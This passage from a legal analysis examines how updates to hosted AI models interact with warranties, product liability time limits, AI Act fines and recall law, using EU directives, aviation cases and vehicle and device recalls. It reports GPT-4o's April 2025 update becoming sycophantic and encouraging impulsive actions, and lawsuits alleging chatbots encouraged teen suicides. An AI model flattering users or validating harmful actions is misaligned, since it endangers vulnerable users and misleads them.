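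In the EU, the subscriber first asks the app maker to fix the app, which it must do free of charge and within a reasonable time. If it fails, the subscriber can ask for a lower price or end the contract, unless the app maker proves that the fault is minor. Suppose the subscriber leaves at the end of April. At €10 a month, the refund is €20 for the two bad months and €70 for the seven remaining prepaid months. The app maker must pay the €90 within 14 days of learning of the decision to leave. A subscriber who stays might get half price for as long as the fault halves the app's value.

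The British subscriber can also demand a repair, and then a price reduction of up to the full amount. But the Act doesn't allow consumers to end the contract over poor quality. Unless the app's own terms or another law allow cancellation, the subscription continues until the end of November.

Suppose that 10,000 EU subscribers leave and the app maker owes them €900,000. M's provider, like OpenAI, caps its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. The app is only a few months old, so the app maker might have paid €80,000 by 1 March. Even if it could prove that M no longer matched its documentation, it would normally recover at most €80,000. The provider could also argue that the refunds are an indirect loss, which the contract excludes. Consumer law protects the subscribers, but the app maker bears most of the loss from a change it didn't make. Claims for physical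 or psychological injury follow separate rules.

### Would stronger warranties freeze a model's faults?

A promise that M will always answer as it did in December 2026 would preserve its mistakes, including dangerous ones. The provider would also break the promise by blocking a newly discovered attack. The explanatory notes raise a related objection to asking every consumer to agree to every update. Companies would struggle to contact everyone, many versions would remain in use, and consumers would complain when old ones stopped working. The provider of a hosted model would also need to keep running every version that any consumer refused to give up.

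This is a good argument against guaranteeing identical behaviour, but the EU and UK rules guarantee a standard of quality. Section 40 allows improvements, and the Directive requires updates when the service would otherwise fall below the standard. An app maker couldn't satisfy Article 19 by leaving subscribers on an old snapshot with a known dangerous fault, because the old version has to conform too.

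Whether the standard rises over time is less clear. Suppose that by 2028 most symptom apps recognise early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and this one still doesn't. The Directive requires a service to have the qualities normal for its type and to remain in conformity throughout the contract. A subscriber could argue that "normal" now includes recognising sepsis. The app maker would reply that the subscriber bought a 2026 app and got what anyone could reasonably expect in 2026. If the subscriber is right, keeping a model unchanged could eventually put the trader in breach.

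Updates that help most people and harm a few are harder to judge. Suppose the new weights raise the share of correct advice from 90% to 94% overall, but lower it from 92% to 80% for pregnant users. Each subscriber has an individual contract, so the average doesn't settle whether the app maker has met its obligations to a pregnant subscriber. If she told the app maker about the pregnancy before signing up, and the maker accepted advice during pregnancy as a purpose of the app, the app has to be fit for that purpose. Otherwise it depends on whether 80% is as good as a consumer could reasonably expect.

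The app maker could fix this without undoing the update for everyone. It could send pregnant users' questions to the old snapshot while it worked on a correction, as long as M's provider still offered that snapshot.

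## Time limits on injury claims and fines

A warranty claim can get the subscriber a refund, but a user injured by the app's advice will want compensation, and that claim can be subject to both a limitation period and an expiry period. In the running example, the user follows the advice on 15 September 2027 and learns on 1 February 2028 that it caused the injury. Updates to M don't affect the limitation period, which depends on what the user knew, but they may change the product's date, on which the expiry period depends. In the EU, an update can also determine which law applies.

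### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products, even if they took reasonable care. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from the original "after 9 December", which had left products released on 9 December under neither directive.

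The 1985 directive didn't mention software, and lawyers disagreed about whether it covered programs supplied over the internet. The European Union's new directive counts software as a product, and its recitals confirm that this includes cloud services and AI systems. M is a component of the symptom app, so the injured user may be able to claim against M's provider as well as the app maker. Neither company can use its terms of service to exclude this liability to the user.

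The app maker might still argue that it supplied only information, which the recitals exclude. It could cite a 2021 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and was injured, but the court held that wrong advice doesn't make a newspaper a defective product. The user could reply that the defect is in the software that produces the advice, and that the new directive expressly covers software. The user has the better argument, though the court hasn't yet applied the new definition to a chatbot.

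Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after release. If the manufacturer retains control after release, courts must also consider when the product left that control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, so a hosted model normally stays under its provider's control for as long as the provider serves it.

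Article 11 lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after release. But this defence fails if the defect comes from software under the manufacturer's control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer also has control over a component that it allows another company to supply or update, so the app maker can't avoid the rule by pointing out that M's provider made the change.

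The Directive could also help the user identify the version. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. According to the recitals, this can include new documents the defendant compiles from its records, such as a list of the weights, filters and instructions in use on 15 September 2027. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to rebut this.

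### When an update restarts the ten years

Article 16 gives an injured person three years to sue. The period starts when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a company that can be held liable. Article 17 adds a final cut-off ten years after the product reached the market or entered service. If an injury takes so long to appear that the person couldn't sue within ten years, the cut-off is 25 years.

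A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. Under the Directive, the test comes first from product safety law, which for a high-risk AI system would probably mean the AI Act's definition. If safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial only if it meets two conditions much like those in the Blue Guide. It must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment, and it must make the product more dangerous or dangerous in a different way.

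A filter that only makes the app safer wouldn't restart the period. New weights could meet both conditions if they made the app miss more emergencies. The manufacturer might reply that it foresaw regular replacement of the weights in its risk assessment. That reply should fail if it considered only improvements, because the test in the definition is whether the manufacturer foresaw the change in performance.

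Recital 39 describes a broader test, under which a change in the product's risk profile could be enough by itself. As with the AI Act, the article takes precedence over the recital.

Under Recital 40, if an update or continuous learning substantially modifies a product, the modified product counts as available on the market from the time of the modification. The provider's deployment log can supply the date of an update. Continuous learning is harder to date because the product may change a little every day.

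The definition compares the product with its *original* performance, so a series of small losses can add up to a substantial modification. A court would still have to decide how large the total loss must be, and without regular tests nobody could say when the app's performance had fallen that far.

Hacker and Holweg want the AI Act and the Directive to use the same test for companies that modify someone else's model. A company that became a new provider under the Act would also become a new manufacturer under the Directive. Companies would then not have to classify the same change twice. But it would be a mistake to extend the Commission's view of a model's lifecycle to expiry periods, because M's provider could then retrain M completely without ever starting a new ten-year period.

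### Two sets of dates for the symptom app

The app reached its first users on 5 October 2026 and the public on 16 November, both before the new directive applies. The claim may therefore depend on whether the new weights of 1 March 2027 were a substantial modification. If they were, the modified app is a new product under Recital 39, and it reached the market after the directive began to apply.

| | If the March change is substantial | If it is minor |
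|---|---|---|
| Date of the product | 1 March 2027 | 5 October or 16 November 2026 |
| Law that applies | The new directive | The 1985 directive |
| Is hosted software a product? | Yes | Disputed |
| Can the app maker rely on the fault having arisen after release? | No | Possibly |
| Three years from knowledge | 1 February 2031 | 1 February 2031 |
| Ten-year cut-off | 1 March 2037 | 5 October or 16 November 2036 |

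The table assumes that the user learned of the defect, the cause of the injury and the companies involved on 1 February 2028. The choice between the two columns moves the ten-year cut-off by less than five months, and the user must sue long before then in either case. Which directive applies matters much more, because the user may have no claim under the old one. The old directive lets a producer escape liability if the defect probably didn't exist when the product entered circulation, and the app worked well at launch.

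The user can also rely on the app maker's fine-tuning of 10 June 2027. If that change was substantial, the new directive applies even if the March change was minor, and the cut-off becomes 10 June 2037.

Recital 39 calls a modified product a new product, and the first supply of a new product places it on the market. On this reading, the new directive, which covers products "placed on the market" after 8 December, applies to a modified product first supplied after that date. The app maker can object that Recital 40 describes a modified product as "made available", a term that also covers later supplies. But the first reading fits the text better, and it prevents a company from keeping a transformed product under the 1985 rules indefinitely.

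A user who subscribed in January 2027 could also argue that the app maker supplied them with a new product on that day. This argument works for kettles, because each kettle has its own release date even if the design is old, but it is weaker for an app whose customers all use the same hosted service. These arguments would be unnecessary if the app had first reached users on 9 December 2026, 23 days after its actual general release.

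Member states must implement the Directive through national law by 9 December 2026. An injured person sues under that national law, and generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a country misses the deadline, its courts must still interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite a statute that clearly contradicts it. Users injured by the same update could therefore have different rights in different countries.

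Some differences are deliberate. A manufacturer can normally escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. The Directive lets member states remove this defence by keeping existing national rules or by adopting new ones for particular types of product.

### Replacement parts on aircraft

Many US states have statutes of repose for defective products, often counted from the first sale to a user. Their lengths and exceptions vary. Suppose a state allows ten years and a user subscribes to the app on 16 November 2034, eight years after its general release. The period would end in November 2036 if the court counts from the app's release, or in November 2044 if it counts from the user's subscription.

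Aviation law deals more directly with products that change after sale. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 (GARA) protects makers of small aircraft from claims over accidents that happen more than 18 years after first delivery. *United States Aviation Underwriters, Inc. v. Nabtesco Corp* (Ninth Circuit, 2012) explains that an accident even one day after the period ends gives no right to sue the manufacturer unless an exception applies. In a Third Circuit case, the first buyer had received the aircraft almost 33 years before the accident. The trial court found no replacement part that restarted the period and ruled for the engine maker, Continental.

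GARA's "rolling provision" gives each replacement part its own 18-year limit on claims. People can bring claims over a fuel pump fitted in year 17 until year 35, but the new pump doesn't extend the limit for the original wings. The EU's Article 17 doesn't separate parts in this way. A substantial modification restarts the period for the modified product, apparently including old faults the update didn't touch.

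In October 2000, the Ninth Circuit held in *Caldwell v. Enstrom Helicopter Corp* that a revised flight manual could be a new part. According to the court's opinion, the passengers' side sued in 1999 over a helicopter crash, alleging that the manual should have warned that the last two gallons of fuel in the tanks would not burn. The manufacturer replied that the 18-year limit had expired. Unlike a general book about flying, a manual for a particular aircraft contains the instructions needed to fly it.

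Under *Caldwell*, a revision to the manual restarted the period only if it concerned the fuel system and was an alleged cause of the accident. The trial judge had dismissed the case before hearing evidence, so the court had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. It therefore let the claim go ahead without deciding whether the manual caused the crash.

Later cases kept the rule narrow. In the Ninth Circuit's *Brewer v. Parker Hannifin Inc* (2008), the plaintiff relied on manuals and mailings about a manufacturer's own products, but another company had overhauled the equipment involved. The court found that the documents were not an integral part of the aircraft that allegedly caused the harm. In the Oklahoma case *Schiewe v. Cessna Aircraft Co*, a trial judge ruled in 2023 that revising a maintenance manual did not restart the period. That ruling has little bearing on flight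 manuals, because the judge had found that both sides agreed a maintenance manual was not a part.

A replacement part can restart the period even if it is identical to the old one. *McAuliffe v. Robinson Helicopter Co* concerned a sightseeing crash that killed the plaintiffs' daughter. Robinson had supplied a new rotor hub and blades in 2018, slightly more than 18 years after it built the helicopter. The trial court required proof that these parts differed substantively from the originals, but in April 2026 the Ninth Circuit found no such requirement in the statute. An application for more time to seek review reached the US Supreme Court in August.

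### New weights as a replacement part

GARA covers only aircraft, but its rule offers a way to think about M. The Delaware Courts set out four things that a plaintiff must show to use the rolling provision:

| Requirement | How it would apply to M |
|---|---|
| Identify the new part | The weights deployed on 1 March 2027, which requires the provider's records |
| Show that someone installed it within 18 years of the accident | Easy, because the injury came about six months later |
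| Show that it was defective and caused the injury | Hard, because the old weights might have given the same advice |
| Show that the defendant made it | M's provider made the new weights, but the app maker did the later fine-tuning |

If M's provider has kept the old snapshot, an expert could put the injured user's question to both versions many times. If the old weights gave the dangerous advice in 2 of 1,000 attempts and the new ones in 300, that would be good evidence that the new weights raised the risk. If both gave it about 300 times, the fault was already in M, and a rule based on parts would leave the original date in place. Hacker and Holweg similarly suggest keeping the base model so that a test can separate its faults from those that a customer's changes introduced.

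System instructions resemble the flight manual in *Caldwell*. They are text, but they help determine how the product operates, so a rewritten instruction could reasonably count as a new part. Documentation that tells developers how to call M is closer to a maintenance manual.

The analogy is limited because a mechanic can replace a rotor without touching the fuel system, while retraining can change a model's behaviour in areas unrelated to the new data. If all the weights counted as one part, each retraining would restart the period for every kind of answer, much like the EU rule. *McAuliffe* fits even less well, because providers constantly copy the same weights onto new servers, and the period would never end if each copy counted as a replacement. Unlike a new rotor, which can have its own manufacturing fault, an exact copy of the weights contains no fault that the original lacked.

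### When an edited web page counts as republished

Defamation law faced a similar problem with websites. Unlike a newspaper article, which has a publication date, a web page is available every day. If each visit counted as a new publication, the time limit for suing would never run out. American courts therefore usually apply the single-publication rule, which starts the time limit on the day the page first appears.

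In *Firth v. State of New York* (2002), the state had put a critical report about a former employee on a government website and later added an unrelated report. New York's highest court held that the addition did not republish the original. The Ninth Circuit similarly held in *Yeager v. Bowlin* (2012), a case about the use of the pilot Chuck Yeager's name and story, that a website republishes a statement only if someone substantively changes the statement or directs the site to a new audience.

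This differs from the same court's later approach to helicopter parts, where an identical replacement was enough to restart the period. The web rule would suit hosted models better in one respect, because an update unrelated to the harmful behaviour wouldn't restart the period. For example, a new filter for questions about medicine doses wouldn't restart it for a claim about chest pain.

But establishing what new weights changed is much harder than comparing two versions of a sentence. A chatbot also doesn't show everyone the same fixed answer. It generated the injured user's answer on 15 September 2027, so for defamation purposes that answer would be a new publication even if M had never changed. The republication rule helps to decide whether an edit matters, but it doesn't supply a release date for a model that produces new text each time.

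### Suits over ChatGPT and Character.AI

American plaintiffs must usually show that a chatbot is a product before they can use strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. An early test was Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to artificial characters. Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after using the app for months.

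In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in its conversations. A missing age check is a matter of design. A harmful reply is harder to classify, because it is both expression and the result of how the company designed and trained the system.

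Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle this and several related cases, so an appeals court will probably never review the ruling. Other courts can follow its reasoning but don't have to.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in a California state court that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him, and their claims included strict liability for defective design. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that he had misused the service. More families filed similar suits in November 2025.

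The Raines' complaint identified the model as GPT-4o and alleged that OpenAI had rushed the model's safety tests before its launch in May 2024. Adam Raine began using ChatGPT in September 2024. OpenAI announced updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 29 January and 27 March 2025, so he used more than one version under the same name. The dates on his saved conversations could be matched with OpenAI's deployment records.

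If the alleged defect was a design choice present from launch, such as a tendency to agree with users, the plaintiffs may not need to know which update produced a particular reply. If they allege that an update made the model more agreeable, they need evidence from before and after it. OpenAI could also defend itself by showing that an update in service before the death had corrected the fault. None of this affects the expiry period yet, because ChatGPT itself is only four years old.

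### Finality and harm from late updates

Expiry periods protect defendants from old claims. Witnesses forget, companies lose records, and insurers struggle to price a risk that never ends. The law firm Reed Smith (2001) reported that suits against aircraft makers had dwindled in the six years after GARA. The firm criticised *Caldwell* for giving manufacturers a reason to stop revising flight manuals when experience revealed a new danger. AVweb's *GARA* warned that each revision or deletion might start another 18-year period.

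This objection is serious, because a law that made a company worse off for issuing a safety warning would be perverse. But under *Caldwell*, the period restarts only for the revised material that allegedly caused the accident, and a manufacturer that leaves a known danger out of the manual may face other claims. The EU's fallback test reduces the problem further, since an update that only lowers risk isn't a substantial modification.

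The EU rule has a gap for minor updates. Suppose another app enters the market on 9 December 2026 and never undergoes a substantial modification. On 1 October 2036, its maker releases a minor update with a dangerous fault.

| Date of injury | Time left to sue |
|---|---|
| 1 November 2036 | 38 days, until 9 December 2036 |
| 10 December 2036 | None |

The Directive makes the app maker liable for faults in its updates, but the ten-year cut-off applies even if the fault is only weeks old. The 25-year period doesn't apply, because it covers injuries that take years to appear, and this injury appears at once. Neither user would get the full three years that Article 16 normally allows.

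Few AI apps will go ten years without a large change, so the gap may rarely decide a case. A user might still have trouble proving that any one change was substantial, especially if the maker had called every update minor. The user might also be able to claim for negligence under national law, but would have to prove carelessness.

A final cutoff on liability is much easier to justify for a retired version than for a product still in service. A company that switched off a model in 2027 can't make it safer in 2037 and may no longer have the hardware to run it, but a company that releases an update in 2036 can test it, record it and insure against it. It would therefore be fairer to restart the expiry period for faults introduced by each update than to let a company avoid liability for a new fault because the product is old.

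GARA also has an exception that removes the protection of the 18-year limit if a manufacturer knowingly misrepresents required safety information to the aviation regulator, or conceals or withholds it. A similar exception for hosted models could stop a provider from benefiting from an update that it deliberately hid when the law required disclosure.

### Time limits on AI Act fines

Fines under the AI Act have separate time limits. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) gives it five years to do so. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

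The five years start on the day of the breach or, if the breach is continuing or repeated, on the day it ends. The model's release date doesn't matter unless the breach happened at release. If M's provider never updates its technical documents to cover the new weights of March 2027, the breach could continue for years without the limitation period starting.

Any action that the Commission takes to investigate the breach starts a new five-year period. The regulation gives four examples: a request for information, a request for access to evaluate the model, an invitation to a structured dialogue, and the opening of proceedings. The total normally can't exceed ten years, although time spent on a case before the Court of Justice doesn't count. Leaving aside small differences in how EU law counts the first day, a late correction by M's provider might lead to these dates:

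| Event | Last day for a fine |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2027: the provider corrects its documents | 1 September 2032 |
| 1 June 2030: the Commission requests information | 1 June 2035 |
| 1 March 2035: the Commission opens proceedings | 1 September 2037, because of the ten-year limit |

If a provider fixes a breach in an unannounced update, the five-year period begins on a day that only the provider knows. The Commission can demand the provider's records, but it needs to suspect the breach before the period runs out.

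These rules cover models, but the Digital Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office direct authority over certain AI systems, including those built by the same company as the underlying model and those that are part of very large online platforms. The European Parliament and Council set a five-year limit for fines over these systems too, but left the details of how that period can restart to a further regulation.

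The Commission published a draft of that regulation on 12 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that six kinds of investigative step would each restart the period, again with a ten-year limit. The consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules by the end of the year. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports the limitation rules but asks for procedural deadlines that treat the parties more equally.

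The draft would cover a chatbot that M's provider built on M, but not normally the symptom app, because another company makes it. In either case, an investigation by the Commission doesn't by itself extend an injured person's time to sue under the Product Liability Directive. A user who waited for the result before suing could miss the 1 February 2031 deadline.

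## Recalls carried out by software update

The injured user in the running example learned the cause 139 days after the injury. Suppose M's provider had found the fault in October 2027 and fixed it overnight. Later users would have been safer, but this user would still have had no reason to connect the injury with the app. Recall law addresses that problem by requiring a company to acknowledge a defect, report it to a regulator and notify owners, as well as provide a free remedy. The regulator also keeps a public record.

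The main duty in a recall starts when the company discovers the fault, or should have discovered it, so the release date matters less than it does under most of the other rules. But the company still needs accurate release dates to work out which versions had the fault.

### The US procedure for vehicles

The procedure is in the U.S. Code's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2022), which is chapter 301 of title 49. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces it. A recall normally has five steps:

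1. The manufacturer learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it affects safety. NHTSA can also begin the process. Under section 30118, in OpenJurist's *49 USC 30118*, it sends the manufacturer an initial decision with the evidence and publishes a notice in the Federal Register. After hearing the manufacturer's reply, it can order a recall.
2. The manufacturer reports the defect to NHTSA within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, about it.
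3. The manufacturer notifies owners and dealers. Under section 30119, in OpenJurist's *49 USC 30119*, the notice must describe the defect, evaluate the risk and explain how and when to get the free remedy.
4. The manufacturer repairs or replaces the vehicle or refunds its price, as section 30120 requires. A software update can be the repair.
5. The manufacturer reports its progress every quarter for two years and then annually for three, according to a summary by PolicyRisk.

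The manufacturer can ask for an exemption if the defect has no real consequence for safety. The remedy need not be free if the first buyer bought the vehicle more than 15 years before the notice, so one part of the procedure depends on the date of a sale.

### Tesla's update without a recall

In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system after crashes into parked emergency vehicles. The dozen crashes injured 17 people and killed one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021). In late September, Tesla sent cars an update that helped Autopilot detect emergency lights in the dark, but it did not file a recall.

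NHTSA (2021) told Tesla in a letter on 12 October that a manufacturer must file a recall notice with any over-the-air update that mitigates a defect posing an unreasonable safety risk. The agency asked for the date and identifier of every release of the update, including any that had run in the background without controlling the car. It asked whether the update would have changed the outcome of each crash under investigation. It also asked whether Tesla would file a recall and, if not, for what technical or legal reason.

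Tesla's reasons are not public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request* (2021) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire response in this investigation, so no public version exists. The notice doesn't identify which request Tesla was answering. InsideEVs reported that Tesla had also sought full confidentiality for its reply to an earlier letter, sent in August.

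The investigation led to a recall 26 months after the October letter, over a different fault: Autopilot's controls did not do enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla decided on the recall on 5 December 2023 "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". It filed five working days later, on 12 December. In *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* (2023), Tesla told owners how to check whether their car was affected and promised a free update.

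By January 2026, Tesla had reported a remedy for 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled vehicles (98.8%), according to NHTSA's completion record. That figure doesn't show whether the update worked. In April 2024, NHTSA had opened a "recall query", an investigation into whether a remedy is adequate, citing 20 crashes. In its own tests with the cabin camera covered, the agency found no difference in when driver warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

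F&I and Showroom reported that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could later reverse it. Tesla had also released further updates that appeared related to NHTSA's concerns, and the agency asked why they were not part of the recall, much the same question it had asked in 2021.

Another investigation, into Tesla's Smart Summon feature, which moves a car with no driver in it, ended in 2026 after six software updates. The public file describes all six in detail. Dashboard Symbols' *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026) quotes the agency's warning that closing the case was not a finding that no safety defect existed.

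### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is closer to the provider of a hosted model because it owns its whole fleet and can update every car. Its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to one software release, dated 20 August 2025, that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software could wrongly determine that a car was blocking the bus and needed to move.

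Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. On 30 October, the company decided to send a fix outside its normal release schedule, and it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo by email whether it had developed a suitable fix and would file a recall. On 2 December, 15 days after updating the last vehicle, Waymo decided to issue a recall.

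The recall covers software released on or after 20 August and before 5 November. Anyone who knows the date of an incident and the software in the car can check whether the car had the faulty version. A user injured by a hosted model usually can't check which version they were using.

Waymo filed at least four more recalls in 2026:

| Fault | Vehicles | Fix or restriction | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
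| Slowing but not stopping for flooded roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive, from 20 April | Decided 24 April |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | New software, 16–29 June | Decided 8 June |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | Freeway driving suspended; final remedy still in development | Filed 19 November |
| Misreading manual traffic control | 4,488 | New software, completed 6 November | Filed 19 November |

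Waymo's flood recall began with changes to maps and weather rules, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). These changes resemble a system-layer change to a language model. They reduced the risk on the day of the incident, but NHTSA (2026) still required Waymo to file an amended report describing a final remedy.

A recall doesn't guarantee that the remedy will last. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported that all its driverless vehicles had the construction-zone software by 29 June. From 1 October to 6 November, cars entered closed lanes in eight incidents. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo changed the software again on 6 November, and three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the eleven incidents, according to *Waymo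 Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The other November recall did follow a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

The school-bus fix may also have failed. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents had occurred after the company reported completing the remedy, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). If Waymo had patched the software without a recall, follow-up would have been harder because NHTSA would have had no official completion date to compare with the later incidents.

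Waymo told NHTSA that it didn't need to send owner notices for the school-bus, flood and construction-zone recalls because it owned all the vehicles. This is a poor precedent for hosted models, because if M's provider counted as M's only owner, it could recall the model without telling anyone who had used it.

### Identifying approved software

The United States lets vehicle manufacturers certify their own cars, but many other countries require type approval, in which an authority approves a design before sale. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers software updates in countries that apply it. Countries outside Europe also use UNECE's vehicle rules.

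The regulation uses an identifier called an RXSWIN for software that affects a vehicle's approval. The X stands for the number of another UN regulation, so software relevant to Regulation 79, on steering, has an R79SWIN. According to itemis, a software vendor, the manufacturer must be able to show which software versions each identifier covers and check whether each update affects the approval. The identifier must change if an update requires a new approval or an extension of the old one. It can stay the same if the update doesn't affect the approval.

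An RXSWIN gives less information about small changes than a content hash does, but more about which changes matter legally. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* contains a document on the regulation's later amendments. Under these amendments, updates to cars already on the road require an identifier for each approval assessed in the update process, unless the manufacturer plans no software updates for the system concerned.

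A similar identifier for the symptom app could cover the weights, instructions and filters together. It would change when a new filter affected advice about emergencies, but not when the app maker altered the colour of a button. Such an identifier would be harder to apply to M itself, for the same reason that M is hard to cover with a change plan.

The UN regulation also requires manufacturers to tell drivers the purpose of an over-the-air update, and any changes to the vehicle's functions, before it runs. That would rule out most silent updates. But an RXSWIN doesn't show whether the earlier software was defective, so it can't replace a recall.

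### When a better medical device means a recall

The FDA distinguishes recalls from ordinary improvements, which it calls enhancements. Under its October 2014 guidance, a change is an enhancement if it improves a device's performance or quality without remedying a violation of the law. The company therefore has to look at the old version as well as the new one. If the old version didn't meet its specifications or work as intended, correcting it will usually be a recall.

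Suppose a heart monitor is specified to detect 95% of dangerous rhythms. If the installed software detects only 88%, an update that brings it up to 95% is a recall. If the software already detects 95%, an update that raises this to 97% is an enhancement. Whether the FDA must approve the new version before release is a separate question.

A company can recall a medical device without anyone returning it, because repairing it by software also counts. If a correction is meant to reduce a health risk, or to remedy a violation that could create one, the company generally has ten working days from starting the correction to report it to the FDA. If the company doesn't have to report a correction, it must keep a record explaining why. The FDA classifies recalls by danger, and Class I means there is a reasonable probability that the device will cause serious harm or death.

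This test works well only if the specification is clear. If the monitor's maker promised only that the monitor would "help detect" dangerous rhythms, it could describe almost any repair as an enhancement. The symptom app's maker could do the same if it never set a minimum share of emergencies the app must recognise.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI rolled out an updated GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later concluded that these changes had probably weakened the signal that limited sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery. The new version could validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

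OpenAI's automated tests and an A/B test with a small number of users had produced good results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before deployment and released the update. Over the weekend, it reviewed user feedback and internal signals, and many people posted examples of the sycophancy online. OpenAI changed the system instructions late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

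OpenAI published explanations on 29 April and 2 May. It admitted that it hadn't announced the update proactively because it had expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes contained too little information. It also promised to treat problems with personality and reliability as reasons to block future launches.

No US recall law clearly covered a general chatbot. In a vehicle recall, the company would have had more to do:

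| Step in a recall | GPT-4o in April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Acknowledge a safety defect | OpenAI publicly admitted the fault, without a formal legal finding |
| Report it to a regulator | Not clearly required |
| Notify the people affected | Public posts, but apparently no notice to each affected user |
| Provide a free remedy | Yes, within about four days of the full rollout |
| Give the regulator a public record | No, though OpenAI's own posts remain available |
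| Report on whether everyone received the remedy | Not required |

Under the vehicle test, a regulator would have to decide whether the sycophancy created an unreasonable safety risk. A model that encourages impulsive actions could plausibly create one, although most of the flattering answers were harmless. The FDA's approach gives a clearer result because the update violated OpenAI's published Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and already ruled out sycophancy. Restoring the old version therefore looks like a correction rather than an enhancement.

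OpenAI handled the repair well, and its account of the cause was fuller than those in some official recall reports. Waymo, for example, left the field for the cause blank in its school-bus report, although it explained the fault elsewhere. OpenAI's important omission was that it didn't notify users individually. Someone who had stopped a medical treatment that weekend with the model's encouragement might have missed the news. Because OpenAI controlled the service, it could probably have identified the accounts that used GPT-4o during those days.

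The closest cases in 2026 were OpenAI's correction of a GPT-5.2 thinking-time setting and Anthropic's reversal of its secret limits on Fable 5. Both were less serious, since neither company restored old weights in response to a safety fault in a new version.

### Can a repair be evidence of a fault?

A silent patch appeals to a company worried about lawsuits because it removes the danger without telling people already harmed that they may have a claim. Notifying them could start the limitation period for some of them, but it would also give them a chance to act while records still existed.

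Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence is meant to keep lawsuits from discouraging repairs. If someone is injured and the company later takes a step that would have made the injury less likely, the injured person can't use that step to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. A court can still admit the evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes that.

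Suppose M's provider corrects the fault on 20 September 2027, five days after the user's injury. Under Rule 407, the user can't use the correction to prove that M was defective. But if another app has pinned the old snapshot and one of its users suffers the same injury on 25 September, Rule 407 doesn't exclude the correction, because it came before that injury. A provider that fixes its alias but leaves the dangerous snapshot available would therefore get less protection from the rule.

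Under Rule 407, an injured person may still be able to obtain the provider's records of the correction during a lawsuit. Many courts allow evidence from an investigation even if they exclude evidence of the repair that followed. Courts have disagreed about whether the rule excludes recall notices, partly because the law often requires companies to send them.

State rules can differ too. California's rule excludes later repairs as evidence of negligence or culpable conduct, but the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the rule does not apply to strict product liability. The Raine family's suit against OpenAI, in a California state court, includes a strict product liability claim, so OpenAI could have more reason to worry there that a later correction to GPT-4o would be used as evidence of a defect.

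### Would a duty to recall delay repairs?

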